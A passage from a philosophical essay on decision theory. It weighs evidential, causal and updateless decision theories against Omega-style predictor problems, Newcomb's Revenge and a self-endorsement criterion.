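Many people who favour paying reason that the right theory is the one an agent would choose for itself. In advance, we judge decision methods by how well we expect to do with them, and a method that leads us to refuse Omega does badly by that standard. If we changed our minds on seeing tails, we would be relying on principles that we now think are mistaken.

Pettigrew's argument seems to support this, but someone who refuses to pay can reject its key step. Omega responds to what the agent is disposed to do, so using a theory can have effects that the acts it recommends don't have. Refusing on tails might then be rational even though it was irrational to remain an agent that would refuse. Parfit takes this view of the traveller who owes the driver money. Calling that combination impossible assumes what the argument was meant to prove.

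The charge of circularity is that an agent needs a decision theory to choose a decision theory. An EDT agent that has just heard "tails" and asks which theory would serve it best in the choice it now faces will answer EDT. Similarly, an agent that always picks the alphabetically first option would pick alphabetic decision theory from a list of theories.

The usual reply is that judging any theory by its own standard is circular in this way, so circularity can't count against only one of them. Pettigrew sees judging a theory by its own standard as an advantage. A money pump shows that a theory does badly in one series of choices, but the theory might make up for this elsewhere, and deciding whether it does requires some way of weighing good results against bad ones. Using the theory's own way of weighing them avoids begging the question against it, because if the theory fails, it fails by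 a standard its defenders accept.

The two sides can still dispute *when* to apply the standard. An EDT agent would replace its theory before the toss, but would keep it after hearing "tails" if no more predictors were to come. An updateless agent gives the same answer both times because it always judges from its prior. The two sides already disagree about whether to keep judging from the prior after the toss, so self-endorsement can't settle the dispute. But because an EDT agent would replace its theory before the toss, it can't defend refusing to pay by claiming that the theory serves it well from every standpoint it will occupy.

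The choice also depends on which predictors the agent expects. In Newcomb's Revenge, which Schwarz considers completely analogous to Newcomb's problem, the predictor gives a million dollars to anyone it believes is disposed to take two boxes. An agent that expected mostly predictors like this would rewrite itself to take both. An updateless agent with the same expectation would also take both, but without changing its theory. Policy Fairness still holds if the predictor responds only to what agents would do. If the predictor rewarded agents for the reasoning behind their choice, the tiling theorems would no longer apply.

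The test therefore needs two restrictions, one on the predictors and one on the time at which the agent chooses:

- **Self-endorsement.** Suppose that others respond only to what an agent does or would do. Before it learns the facts on which its commitments depend, an agent following the rule should not prefer to replace it. The rule should also not treat predictors differently just because of when the agent happened to adopt it.

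CDT and EDT fail the first part, and the program that the CDT agent writes on Wednesday fails the second. UDT 1.1 passes both, but it does so with any prior, because the proof of tiling doesn't depend on where the agent's probabilities came from. Even the agent that expected to meet generous lizards passes. It would turn down a free rewrite from someone on Earth that would give it a better prior, because under its present prior the lizards may reward it for staying as it is.
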